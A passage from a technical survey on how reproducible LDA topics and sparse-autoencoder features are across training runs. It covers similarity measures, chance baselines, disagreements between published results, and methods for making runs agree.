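| A | gene, genome, DNA, sequence, protein, cell, mutation, chromosome, expression, human |
| B | gene, DNA, genome, sequence, cell, protein, chromosome, species, evolution, organism |

The lists share seven words. Jaccard overlap divides the number of shared words by the number of different words in the two lists together:

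$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}=\frac{7}{13}\approx 0.54.$$

This is stricter than it looks. Two lists that differ in a single word score only $9/11$, or 0.82.

Jaccard overlap ignores the order of the words. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) takes it into account by comparing the top word of each list, then the top two, then the top three, and so on. Mantyla, Claes and Farooq (2018), in *Measuring LDA Topic Stability from Clusters of Replicated Runs*, use the form

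$$\mathrm{RBO}=\frac{X_d}{d}\,p^d+\frac{1-p}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{X_i}{i}\,p^i,$$

where $X_i$ is the number of words that the two top-$i$ lists share, $d$ is the length of the lists, and $p$ sets how quickly the weight falls down the list. With $p=0.9$, the lists above score 0.80, because their disagreements come near the bottom. If the three unshared words stood at the top of each list and the seven shared ones followed in the same order, RBO would fall to 0.43 while Jaccard overlap stayed at 0.54.

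Both measures discard the probabilities. Jensen-Shannon similarity uses them. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two topics' word distributions and $M$ is their average, it equals

$$1-\tfrac12\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)}-\tfrac12\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}.$$

Identical topics score 1, and topics with no words in common score 0. Comparing each topic with the average avoids the division by zero that would occur if a word had zero probability under one topic.

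The invented six-word genetics topic from earlier has a Jensen-Shannon similarity of 0.88 to its blend with a quarter of the data-analysis topic. Their Jaccard overlap depends on how many top words are compared. It is 1 for the top two words, since both topics begin with "gene" and "genome", and 0.5 for the top three, since the third word is "species" in one topic and "data" in the other.

Researchers can also compare the documents that two topics cover. Hosseiny Marani and Baumer see an advantage in this, because words with similar meanings can change places in a topic's word list while the topic still covers much the same documents.

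### Repeated runs of LDA

Mantyla and colleagues ran LDA 20 times, with 20 topics per run, on 271,236 notes that programmers wrote about their changes to the Firefox browser. They then grouped all 400 topics into 20 clusters and measured how similar the topics in each cluster were.

The most stable cluster had an average RBO of 0.95. Its topics were about reversing earlier changes, with top words such as "backed", "changeset" and "tree". The least stable cluster scored 0.34, and its top words ("update", "add", "changes") could describe almost any note. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.81 in the best cluster (about nine of ten top words shared), 0.46 in the middle one (about six) and 0.29 in the worst (four or five). A topic in the middle cluster therefore changed about four of its ten top words from run to run. Some of that change may come from the clustering, which did not have to take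 exactly one topic from each run. The middle cluster contained more than 20 topics.

RBO, Jaccard overlap and two other measures ranked the clusters similarly, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.98. The choice of measure may therefore affect the stability score more than it affects which topics look unstable.

In *Improving Reliability of Latent Dirichlet Allocation by Assessing Its Stability*, Rieger, Koppers and colleagues (2020) developed a single score for comparing whole runs. They compared topics by the Jaccard overlap of their more important words, about 100 per topic, and built a tree that joined the most similar topics first. They then cut the tree so that each cluster came as close as possible to containing exactly one topic from every run. The score, S-CLOP, is 1 if every cluster meets that condition. For two runs of 50 topics, each topic left in a cluster by itself lowers the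 score by 0.01.

Rieger and colleagues fitted 50 topics to 7,657 articles from *USA Today*, in 100 sets of 100 runs. A run's average score against the others in its set ranged from 0.80 to 0.88. If unmatched topics accounted for the whole shortfall from 1, a pair of runs would have had between 12 and 20 unmatched topics out of their combined 100. The choice of run therefore mattered, and they suggest keeping the run that agrees best with the others. When they chose each run this way from 50 candidates, the chosen runs scored between 0.86 and 0.90 against one another. This makes the published result more repeatable, but it favours typical runs over unusual ones that might contain something interesting.

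S-CLOP has a weakness as an absolute score. It cuts the tree using only the run each topic came from, so two unrelated topics can count as a pair if neither has a closer partner. Unrelated runs would therefore score above zero, by an amount that would depend on the data.

### Matching the features of two SAEs

For SAE features, the usual measure is the cosine similarity between decoder directions. Suppose run A has features A1 and A2, run B has B1 and B2, and the cosines are:

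| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Nearest-neighbour matching gives each feature in run A its closest counterpart in run B. Both choose B1, and the average cosine is $(0.90+0.85)/2=0.875$.

One-to-one matching gives each feature only one partner and finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives a total of 1.00, while pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.05. The method therefore chooses the second pairing, whose average similarity is only 0.525. For large dictionaries, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every one.

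Nearest-neighbour matching is suited to someone who has found A1 useful and wants to know whether run B also learned it. In this example, A1's nearest neighbour in run B is very close. To compare the dictionaries as a whole, one-to-one matching is better because it accounts for run B having one direction where run A has two. The nearest-neighbour average also depends on which run the matching starts from. Starting from run B, it is 0.55 here.

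Hosseiny Marani and Baumer describe the same trade-off for topics. Letting several topics match the same partner makes a model full of vague, overlapping topics look stable, but requiring a separate partner for each topic leaves some matched to topics they are barely related to.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* adds a stricter rule that counts a pair only if its cosine is above 0.7 and neither feature has another candidate above 0.7. No pair in the example qualifies, because B1 has two candidates above 0.7. At this threshold, run B contains both of run A's features under nearest-neighbour matching, one under one-to-one matching and none under the strict rule.

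On real SAEs, nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching usually count the same features as matched. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found a Jaccard overlap of 0.978 between the two sets of matched features. Paulo and Belrose also found only a small difference between the methods. This is convenient because nearest-neighbour matching takes much less compute.

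### Averages and thresholds

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, summarise the agreement between two SAEs as the average cosine under the best one-to-one matching. They call it the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For dictionaries with $F$ features each, whose decoder directions are $a_i$ and $b_j$, it is

$$\text{PW-MCC}=\frac{1}{F}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\big|\cos(a_i,\,b_{\pi(i)})\big|,$$

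where $\pi$ runs over all one-to-one pairings. The absolute value means that two opposite directions count as a perfect match. That suits methods in which the sign of a component is arbitrary, but most SAE features can only be positive, so a feature pointing the opposite way has the opposite effect on the reconstruction. Dropping the absolute value would be safer for SAEs.

An average score of 0.6 could mean that every feature has a mediocre counterpart, or that 60 per cent have an excellent one and the rest have nothing close. The average also gives equal weight to rare and common features. In one of Song and colleagues' SAEs, the 127 rarest features, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average similarity of 0.51, while the 33 most common averaged 0.96.

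Paulo and Belrose report the fraction of features that return. They match features twice, once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction, and call a feature shared if both matchings give it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They chose this rule after seeing that the similarities formed two groups, one high and one low.

A cosine of 0.7 is a loose standard, since it allows an angle of 45.6 degrees. Two features could each match a third at this level and still be at right angles to each other. The threshold is defensible mainly because of evidence about how matched features behave. Lim and colleagues compared the activations of matched features on the same text and found a median correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for a feature's second-best match. This check is the SAE equivalent of comparing topics by their documents. *PhysSAE* (2026), which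 studies networks that solve equations from physics, also reports the correlation between activations, on the grounds that directions and activations can behave differently.

Song and colleagues tested whether similar directions also have similar meanings. They had a language model describe both features in each matched pair and rate how similar the descriptions were from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and the least similar pairs averaged 1.7. Each average comes from only 20 pairs, and the top group is too broad to show whether 0.7 is a better threshold than 0.6 or 0.8. Researchers can avoid depending on a single threshold by reporting the share of matches at several.

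The measured share of stable features also depends on whether dead features are counted, since these have no reason to agree between runs. In one of Lim and colleagues' settings, 3 per cent of all features were stable, but the figure was about 16 per cent among features that still fired regularly. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) treats a feature as dead if the cosine between its encoder and decoder directions is below a set minimum. Including and excluding dead features are both reasonable, but a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which features were counted.

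### How much agreement to expect by chance

A simple formula estimates how well a direction's best match would score in a random dictionary. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is close to a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. The largest of $F$ such values is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln F}{d}}.$$

For 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, this gives $\sqrt{2\times 9.70/768}\approx 0.16$. This is a slight overestimate, and a more precise calculation gives about 0.14. So an average cosine of 0.3 is much weaker evidence of stability than 30 per cent of features returning.

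The chance level is lower in larger models such as Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have three times as many dimensions. For a share based on the 0.7 threshold, the chance level is essentially zero, because in 768 dimensions a cosine of 0.7 is more than 19 standard deviations from the mean for evenly spread random directions.

The formula assumes that decoder directions spread evenly over the whole space, but trained ones don't. They reconstruct activations that vary much more in some directions than in others, so two unrelated dictionaries will concentrate in the same part of the space. If 16,384 directions were confined to 100 dimensions, the best match by chance would have a cosine of about 0.4. Gerasimov and colleagues found that rarely returning features spread over the equivalent of only about 60 per cent of the available dimensions. Researchers therefore need to measure the chance level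 for a real SAE.

One baseline is to train the SAEs as usual and then apply a single random rotation to all of one dictionary. This keeps every angle within that dictionary but destroys its relation to the other. When Lim and colleagues did this, no pair reached 0.7. *PhysSAE* uses a simpler baseline of two random dictionaries of the same size.

But rotating a dictionary also turns it away from the directions in which the activations vary most, which removes the crowding that could create false matches. A stricter baseline would draw random directions that follow the correlations in the real activations, as Korznikov and colleagues did to initialize some of their frozen decoders. If two such random dictionaries matched nearly as well as two trained ones, the trained pair's agreement would show only that both SAEs were trained on the same data.

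### How often a single feature returns

Someone who plans to rely on one feature needs to know whether that feature returns, whatever the rest of the dictionary does. Gerasimov and colleagues train one SAE as the anchor and $N$ others with different seeds. A feature's reappearance rate is the share of the other runs that contain a match for it:

$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(e_i^{(0)},e_j^{(k)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

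Here $e_i^{(0)}$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$ in the anchor run, $e_j^{(k)}$ is the decoder direction of feature $j$ in run $k$, and the bold 1 equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise.

They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. The average return rate was about 0.75, but few features were close to it. Many returned in nearly every run, and a smaller group returned in almost none. The average is also the share of features we would expect to find in any other run.

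Paulo and Belrose's results show the same division into two groups. In their main comparison, 58 per cent of features had no counterpart in a second run. If every feature had the same chance of returning, only $0.58^8$, or about 1 per cent, would have no counterpart in any of eight other runs. In their comparison of nine SAEs, about 35 per cent had none. So most of the instability comes from particular features, and a dictionary with a poor overall score can still contain stable ones.

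Finding the stable features takes far fewer than 96 runs. A feature that returns in half of all runs would return in both of two new runs 25 per cent of the time, but in all of six new runs only 1.6 per cent of the time. At 12 hours per SAE, as in the frozen-decoder experiments, six extra runs would take three days on one GPU. However, this procedure gives no return rate for features that the anchor run failed to learn.

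### Why published figures disagree

In January 2025, Paulo and Belrose reported that two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of their features, and that two SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. They found that TopK SAEs agreed less than older ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. In May 2025, Song and colleagues reported that TopK SAEs could reach a PW-MCC of about 0.80. On Pythia-160M, TopK scored 0.82 and their standard ReLU SAE scored 0.47.

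Some of this conflict arises because one paper reports a share and the other reports an average. Each paper includes enough detail to estimate its SAEs' score on the other paper's measure.

Paulo and Belrose's features had an average similarity of 0.72 if the encoder and decoder matchings gave them the same partner, and 0.33 if not. The 42 per cent of features that were shared must have the same partner in both matchings, so at least 42 per cent belong to the higher group. The overall average is therefore between $0.42\times0.72+0.58\times0.33\approx0.49$ and 0.72.

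Of Song and colleagues' TopK pairs, 83 per cent had a cosine of at least 0.58, so at most 83 per cent can have reached 0.7. The average of 0.82 also sets a minimum. About 54 per cent of pairs would have to be above 0.7, even if all of those were perfect matches and every other pair sat at the top of its range.

On a common scale, then, the comparison is 0.82 with something between 0.49 and 0.72, or 54 to 83 per cent with 42 per cent. The measure may explain much of the apparent gap of 40 points, but at least 10 points remain. (The second comparison is a little generous to Song and colleagues, whose figures use only decoder directions.)

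The rest has to come from the SAEs and their training:

| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues | Who should see more agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 32,768 | 16,384 | Song and colleagues |
| Activations | output of the sixth MLP | residual stream at layer 8 | Song and colleagues, if either |
| Training text | 8 billion tokens | 500 million tokens | Paulo and Belrose |
| Settings | no tuning for agreement | highest PW-MCC in a sweep | Song and colleagues |

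For the first three rows, the last column relies on Paulo and Belrose's own experiments. Agreement fell as they made SAEs wider and rose as they trained them longer. Training time therefore can't explain the gap, since it should have given Paulo and Belrose the higher agreement. The residual stream is the model's running vector, and an MLP is one of the parts that add to it. MLP features agreed more than residual-stream features on two other models, but not on Pythia.

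Tuning could explain a great deal. Song and colleagues tried six values of $k$, the number of active features, from 20 to 640, and the SAE with $k=20$ was the most consistent. Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement falls as $k$ rises. Lim and colleagues found a large effect on Pythia-70M, where the share of features that returned in both of two other runs was 64 per cent at $k=64$, 56 per cent at $k=128$ and 3 per cent at $k=256$. A score of 0.80 is therefore evidence of what a TopK SAE can reach with favourable settings, and researchers who choose $k$ for other reasons may get a much lower score.

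Later counts with the 0.7 threshold support an explanation based on width and setting. Gerasimov and colleagues found an average of 75 per cent, and Lim and colleagues found 64 per cent at best, both in residual-stream SAEs with 16,384 features or fewer. Both figures are well above the 42 per cent that Paulo and Belrose found with much the same kind of measure. The models and values of $k$ also differ, so nobody can yet say how much each factor contributes.

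The disagreement about TopK and ReLU SAEs is harder to settle. Paulo and Belrose compared them on GPT-2 and found TopK less stable even at the same sparsity. Song and colleagues compared the most consistent version of each, whatever its sparsity. Their most consistent ReLU SAE used the strongest L1 penalty they tried, so a stronger penalty might have made it more consistent.

Their standard SAE also had many dead or nearly dead features, which lower an average taken over the whole dictionary. If live features averaged 0.80 and dead ones matched only by chance, at about 0.15, half the dictionary would have to be dead to account for the low score of 0.47. Recalculating the score for live features alone would show how much of the difference between the two designs is not due to dead features.

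The dispute remains open, and the ICLR 2026 abstract of *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* still describes TopK as more dependent on the seed. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the ranking of designs changed with the language model. JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, came sixth of seven designs on Pythia-160M with 0.49 and second on Gemma-2-2B with 0.74. Researchers therefore can't safely assume that an SAE is as stable as a published one of the same design, and have to retrain the SAE in question to find out.

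## Why topics and features change between runs, and what makes them agree

Retraining an SAE shows which features change but not why, and the fix depends on the cause. If a run has stopped at a poor solution, a better starting point may help. If several different solutions fit the data equally well, better training won't make runs agree until the researcher adds a rule that excludes all but one.

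### Many local solutions

Suppose a newspaper prints equal numbers of articles on British politics, American politics, British sport and American sport. In each article, 60 per cent of the words concern the subject ("election" or "match") and 40 per cent concern the country ("London" or "Washington"). An analyst fits two topics and, for simplicity, gives each article only one of them. Grouping the articles by subject fits better than grouping them by country, giving the words a geometric mean probability of 0.39 rather than 0.34. But a run that starts with the country grouping will stay there. Moving a British article to the American topic makes the fit worse, because "London" has almost no probability under that topic.

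On real corpora, a topic model can get stuck at far more suboptimal solutions. In *Navigating the Local Modes of Big Data*, Roberts, Stewart and Tingley (2016) describe the competing solutions as separate peaks of one objective, and recommend starting from a solution computed from word co-occurrences instead of from random numbers. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2012) point out in *A Practical Algorithm for Topic Modeling with Provable Guarantees* that finding the most likely topics is NP-hard even when there are only two, so no known method can find the highest peak quickly for every corpus.

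Rieger and colleagues object that a fixed starting point restricts LDA to a subset of its possible solutions, which may be stable but harder to interpret. They instead leave the fitting procedure unchanged and keep the run that agrees best with the others. Choosing from as few as ten runs raises the lowest average agreement from 0.80 to 0.84 but leaves the highest at 0.88, so the main benefit is avoiding the worst runs. One atypical run on the *USA Today* articles had six topics of common function words, but it also had topics on video games, terrorism and a debate about gender that had no close match in three more typical runs. A researcher who keeps only the typical run therefore loses these unusual topics along with the uninformative ones.

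SAE training also has many local solutions. Gerasimov and colleagues trained all their GPT-2 SAEs on the same data in the same order, so the random starting weights alone explain why the average feature was missing from a quarter of the other runs. They call a feature unstable if it appears in at most 5 per cent of other runs and stable if it appears in at least 95 per cent. As they increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 per cent, so unfinished training explains only part of the disagreement.

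A better start seems to help SAEs only to a limited extent. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* includes a test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In one version, each decoder direction started identical to its encoder direction and kept a length of one throughout training. The share of features with a similar decoder direction in another run rose from 4 to 48 per cent. But only 1.7 per cent also passed a stricter test that required the encoder directions to match, so most of these features probably still fired on different inputs. The experiment changed the start and the length constraint together, so their effects are hard to separate.

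### Data order and settings

Agrawal, Fu and Menzies (2016), in *What is Wrong with Topic Modeling?*, fitted LDA twice to Stack Overflow posts, shuffling the posts each time. Only 3 of the 40 topics kept all nine of their top words. The paper reports that 25 topics shared at most five of the nine with their closest match, although its printed list shows 21. One topic, about Visual Studio, kept two. The larger experiments changed the random seed along with the order, so their scores don't show the effect of order alone.

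Their remedy, LDADE, searches for settings that make LDA stable:

1. Draw ten random combinations of the number of topics and LDA's two Dirichlet parameters.
2. Score each combination by how consistently groups of top words reappear when LDA runs repeatedly on reshuffled data.
3. Create new combinations by taking one existing combination and adding 0.7 times the difference between two others, and keep a new one if it scores at least as well as the one it would replace.
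4. Repeat the third step for three rounds.

On Stack Overflow, the worst match rose from two shared words to five. Tuning also improved a classifier that used the topics to pick out relevant documents. Agrawal and colleagues report that the search made LDA three to five times slower. That figure seems to compare tuning with an untuned experiment that already repeats LDA many times, since tuning in their pseudocode takes about 4,000 fits, with 100 for each of about 40 combinations of settings.

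Part of the gain probably comes from using fewer topics, which leaves less room for disagreement between runs. The tuned list for Stack Overflow has 27 topics instead of 40. Rieger and colleagues add that some settings may give higher stability scores regardless of the data, and that nobody checked whether people could interpret the tuned topics. LDADE therefore finds a more repeatable model, but it doesn't solve the instability for an analyst who needs 40 topics.

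Settings matter as much for SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features:

| SAE | Active features | Explained variance | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
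| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |

(Another of their tables gives 8.0 per cent unstable and 44.7 per cent stable for what appears to be the same TopK setting with 64 active features, so small differences deserve little weight.)

These results support Paulo and Belrose in the dispute over whether TopK is less stable than ReLU. With about 60 active features each, the ReLU SAE had far fewer unstable features than the TopK SAE, but it also explained less of the variance. When the two were matched on explained variance, 0.6 per cent of features were unstable for ReLU, with 91 active features, and 5.3 per cent for TopK, with 32. The ReLU SAE therefore used nearly three times as many active features, which makes each activation harder to read. Greater stability can also require only a small loss of sparsity.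 JumpReLU with 93 active features matched TopK with 80 on explained variance and had about a third as many unstable features.

The layer also has a large effect. In TopK SAEs with 64 active features, 22 per cent of features were unstable on layer 4 of GPT-2 and 3 per cent on layer 10. The training text may also contribute. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Cho and colleagues (2025), who found that SAEs agreed better when trained on text the language model itself had written. Cho and colleagues suggest that outside text is partly unlike anything the model has learned to handle.

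### Anchor words and unique topics

The blends of genetics and data analysis described earlier show a deeper problem, because we cannot distinguish them from the original topics, however much fitting we do.

Topic-model theorists usually deal with this by assuming that every topic has an anchor word, which never occurs in any other topic. In symbols, if $A_{ik}$ is the probability of word $i$ under topic $k$, then $i$ is an anchor for $k$ when

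$$A_{ik}\ge p>0 \quad\text{and}\quad A_{ik'}=0 \ \text{ for every other topic } k'.$$

Arora, Ge and Moitra (2012), in *Learning Topic Models*, suggest "soccer" as an anchor for a sports topic. Most sports articles may never mention soccer, but any article that does is at least partly about sport. *Sparse topic modeling via spectral decomposition and thresholding* (2023) traces this anchor condition to 2003 work on making a related kind of factorisation unique.

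In a corpus with only the two invented topics of genetics and data analysis, "gene" is an anchor word for the first and "data" for the second. The blended topics have no anchor words, because every word in one blend also occurs in the other. Requiring anchor words therefore rules out the blends and leaves the original pair.

Anchor words also make the topics easy to compute. Arora and colleagues' practical algorithm first gives each word a profile, the probabilities of the words that appear in the same documents. An anchor word's profile reflects its topic alone. Any other word's profile is a weighted average of the anchors' profiles, and the weights are the probabilities that the word came from each topic.

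Suppose genetics and data analysis are equally common. "Genome" has a probability of 0.4 under genetics and 0.1 under data analysis, so 80 per cent of its occurrences come from genetics. Its profile is therefore

$$0.8\times\text{profile of "gene"}+0.2\times\text{profile of "data"}.$$

The algorithm works in the opposite direction. It finds the 0.8 by comparing the profiles, and it gets the frequency of "genome", 25 per cent of the corpus, by counting. Since genetics makes up half the corpus, Bayes' rule gives the correct probability of "genome" under genetics, $0.8\times0.25/0.5=0.4$.

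The algorithm finds anchors by repeatedly adding the word whose profile lies farthest from the space spanned by the anchors already chosen. The only random step is a projection that saves time, so repeated runs on the same corpus should nearly always agree. Arora and colleagues report results about as good as Gibbs sampling's in a tenth of the time or less.

It is less certain how well real texts meet the condition. Arora, Ge and Moitra write that it usually holds, and argue that this is natural when a vocabulary has thousands of words and a model has 50 to 100 topics. But the evidence they cite comes from topics fitted by ordinary methods, which may have missed places where a word belongs to a second topic. Adding the invented evolution topic to the small example breaks the condition. "Gene" and "species" also occur under evolution, and "genome" occurs under data analysis, so genetics has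 no anchor left. "Soccer" likewise stops being an anchor when an election report is about "soccer moms".

Rare anchors are also a difficulty, because one term in the number of documents that the theory requires grows as $1/p^6$, where $p$ is the anchor's probability in its topic. Halving $p$ multiplies this term by 64. The required number of documents is an upper bound, and practical algorithms may need far less data.

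Later researchers have loosened the assumption. *Anchor-Free Correlated Topic Modeling* (2016) looks for conditions that identify topics without anchor words. *Testing Hypotheses of Covariate Effects on Topics of Discourse* (2025) keeps the anchors but treats them as a constraint on the solution instead of a fact about the corpus. This gives a more definite answer, but it is more definite partly because of the constraint and not because of the texts.

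### The spark condition for sparse dictionaries

An SAE faces a similar question: given the true directions, does each activation vector have only one sparse code? The answer depends on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a combination of the others. If a vector $x=Dz$ uses at most $k$ directions from the dictionary $D$, its code $z$ is the only one that sparse whenever

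$$\text{spark}(D)>2k.$$

To prove this, suppose a second code $z'$ also used at most $k$ directions and gave the same vector. Then $D(z-z')=0$. Since $z-z'$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, some group of $2k$ or fewer directions would be dependent, which contradicts the condition.

The earlier dictionary of east, north and north-east has a spark of 3, because any two of the directions are independent but all three lie in one plane. The condition therefore guarantees a unique code only for vectors that use a single direction. The guarantee fails for vectors that use two, because east plus north equals 1.41 times north-east.

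Random directions easily meet the condition. In 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2's activation vectors, their spark is almost surely 769, which allows 384 active features at once. SAEs with 64 active features are well within that limit. But real features are probably not arranged like random directions. If a model stores the days of the week around a circle in a plane, any three of those seven directions are linearly dependent, and the guarantee for the whole dictionary covers only one active feature at a time. The curved concepts that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama suggest that such arrangements are common.

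Nobody can check the condition on a real model, because the true directions are unknown. Even for a known dictionary of 16,384 directions with 64 active, a direct check would cover more than $10^{323}$ groups of 128. The theorem also assumes perfect reconstruction. An SAE that leaves a tenth of the variance unexplained can fail to distinguish directions that are only nearly linearly dependent.

A unique code for a known dictionary also doesn't guarantee that the dictionary is unique. Recovering the dictionary's directions, up to their order and length, requires data with enough different combinations of features and a training method that finds the solution. Still, the condition suggests that features with plenty of dimensions to themselves should recur across runs, while features that share a few dimensions with many others should not.

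### Which features fail to return

Gerasimov and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on this question. They compared the stable and unstable features of their GPT-2 SAEs, each trained on a billion tokens.

Unstable features were rarer, firing on an average of 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable features. A rare feature has fewer training examples and contributes less to the loss, so its final weights probably depend more on the random start. This agrees with Song and colleagues' finding that the rarest features matched worst.

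Larger topics may also be more stable across runs. In Rieger and colleagues' newspaper corpus from the second half of 2016, the examples of stable topics were the Trump and Clinton campaigns and the Olympic medals, two of the biggest stories of those months. This is only suggestive, because the study did not test whether larger topics were more stable.

Unstable features were also more likely than stable ones to be about spelling rather than meaning. A language model described many of them with phrases like "the substring 'Tro' at the start of words", while typical stable features responded to the phrase "no longer" or to words about peace and calm. Among descriptions that scored above 0.7 on detection, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent for unstable features and 11.3 per cent for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1 per cent and 32.0 per cent, respectively. GPT-5 correctly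 classified 88 of 100 new descriptions, half from each group, as stable or unstable without any other information about the features.

Some of this contrast could come from the explainer, since a language model given a few unrelated words may resort to describing their letters. But the explainer probably doesn't account for all of it, because the tokens that activated the features showed much the same pattern, with punctuation and word fragments prominent among the unstable features.

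Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much stable and unstable features matter by switching off random sets of each. They removed four unstable features for every stable one to compensate for differences in how often and how strongly the two groups fire. Based on average firing rates, this removed about 1.6 times as many individual activations from the unstable group. Yet removing unstable features barely changed the explained variance, while removing stable ones reduced it substantially. GPT-2's next-token predictions followed the same pattern when the researchers replaced its activations with the SAE's reconstructions. Someone who wants to explain most of what an SAE captures can therefore ignore the unstable features with little loss. This is less reassuring for a safety researcher looking for a rare behaviour, because a feature that is unimportant on average can still matter a great deal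 on the few inputs where it fires.

They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Over a wide range of matching thresholds, few of those features were stable. In this comparison, the stability of the features reflected what GPT-2 had learned, but their descriptions could get high detection scores even when the model was untrained.

### Different axes in a shared subspace

An unstable feature can reflect real structure. Suppose some activations vary within a plane. Run A learns the directions east and north, and run B learns north-east and north-west. Both can rebuild these points exactly:

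| Point | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 east, 1 north | 1 east + 1 north | 1.41 north-east |
| 1 north | 1 north | 0.71 north-east + 0.71 north-west |
| 1 east, 2 north | 1 east + 2 north | 2.12 north-east + 0.71 north-west |

Each run uses five active features in total, so a TopK SAE does not favor one pair over the other. The two pairs span the same plane along different axes.

Here each direction is 45 degrees from its nearest counterpart, and the cosine of 0.71 just passes the usual matching threshold of 0.7. But if we add a third dimension and run A uses three perpendicular axes, run B could use $(2,2,-1)/3$, $(-1,2,2)/3$ and $(2,-1,2)/3$. These are also perpendicular and span the same space, but none of them has a cosine above 0.67 with any of run A's axes, so a feature-by-feature comparison would find no matches.

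Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. A subspace fitted to the unstable features of one run captured those of other runs almost as well. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions in one run also worked nearly as well on a different run. Unstable features therefore tend to lie in the same region of activation space across seeds.

However, the region is large. By their measure it has the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable features. A random subspace of 460 dimensions would capture about 60 per cent of the variation in any set of features, so the overlap between runs has to be compared with that figure, not with zero. The results fit the idea that runs use different axes in a shared space, but that space has far more dimensions than a plane.

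A simulation shows that the mechanism can work as described. It used a dictionary of 100 true features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in one plane. Each artificial activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 ordinary features almost perfectly, but a learned feature from the plane returned in only about a quarter of the other runs and matched the true features poorly. The plane itself returned much more consistently than chance would predict. The spark condition would lead us to expect this, since any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent.

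Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the lost directions. They took activations in which exactly one unstable feature fired and added the reconstruction error back to that feature's direction. If the SAE has handled the other features correctly, the result is close to the true feature. Grouping these corrected vectors into 20 clusters gave directions that matched the true features substantially better. But the method relied on knowing that there were 20 features. Putting the new directions into the SAE and retraining its encoder also did not improve reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues present the method as a diagnostic and don't claim that shared subspaces explain every unstable feature in a real model.

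### Pooling features from several runs

If single runs miss or misplace features, a researcher can combine several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 that recurred most often. They used these as the starting dictionary of a new SAE, which they trained briefly on about 2 million tokens.

The pooled SAE had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary one and explained nearly as much variance. A modest number of source runs produced most of the gain. An SAE that started instead from the features that recurred least often did worse than one that started from random numbers and had the same short training.

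On the SAEBench tests, the changes were small:

| Score | Ordinary SAE | Pooled SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| SCR, 20 features removed | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| TPP, 20 features removed | 0.107 | 0.090 |

Chanin measured noise thresholds for the first two scores on a different SAE, and only the gain in automated interpretation exceeds them. Chanin advises against using the last two scores. The safest reading is that pooling improved stability without obvious harm.

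The main drawback of pooling is the extra training, since ten source runs take ten times the computing of one. Using the same computing to train one SAE for longer is not equivalent, because a single SAE trained on the same total of 10 billion tokens still had 8 per cent unstable features. Pooling also doesn't change which features lower the training loss. In one example, every chosen feature began with a return rate of about 0.3 or more, but some fell below that after the brief training. Reducing the reconstruction error moved these features toward less repeatable directions, which suggests that those directions carry some information about the activations.

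### Penalising the weights

Another method, which takes less compute, adds a term to the loss that penalises large weights. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* tested a squared (L2) penalty on TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. With the penalty, the share of live features that passed the strict test of matching in both encoder and decoder rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent.

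With the penalty and 40 active features per input, only 1,699 of the dictionary's 16,384 features survived. Thirty-five per cent of 1,699 is about 600 features, while 2 per cent of the full dictionary would be about 330, so the number of shared features grew much less than the percentage. The paper suggests that the penalty mostly selects a smaller dictionary. Training an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 features would test this, but the experiments did not include one.

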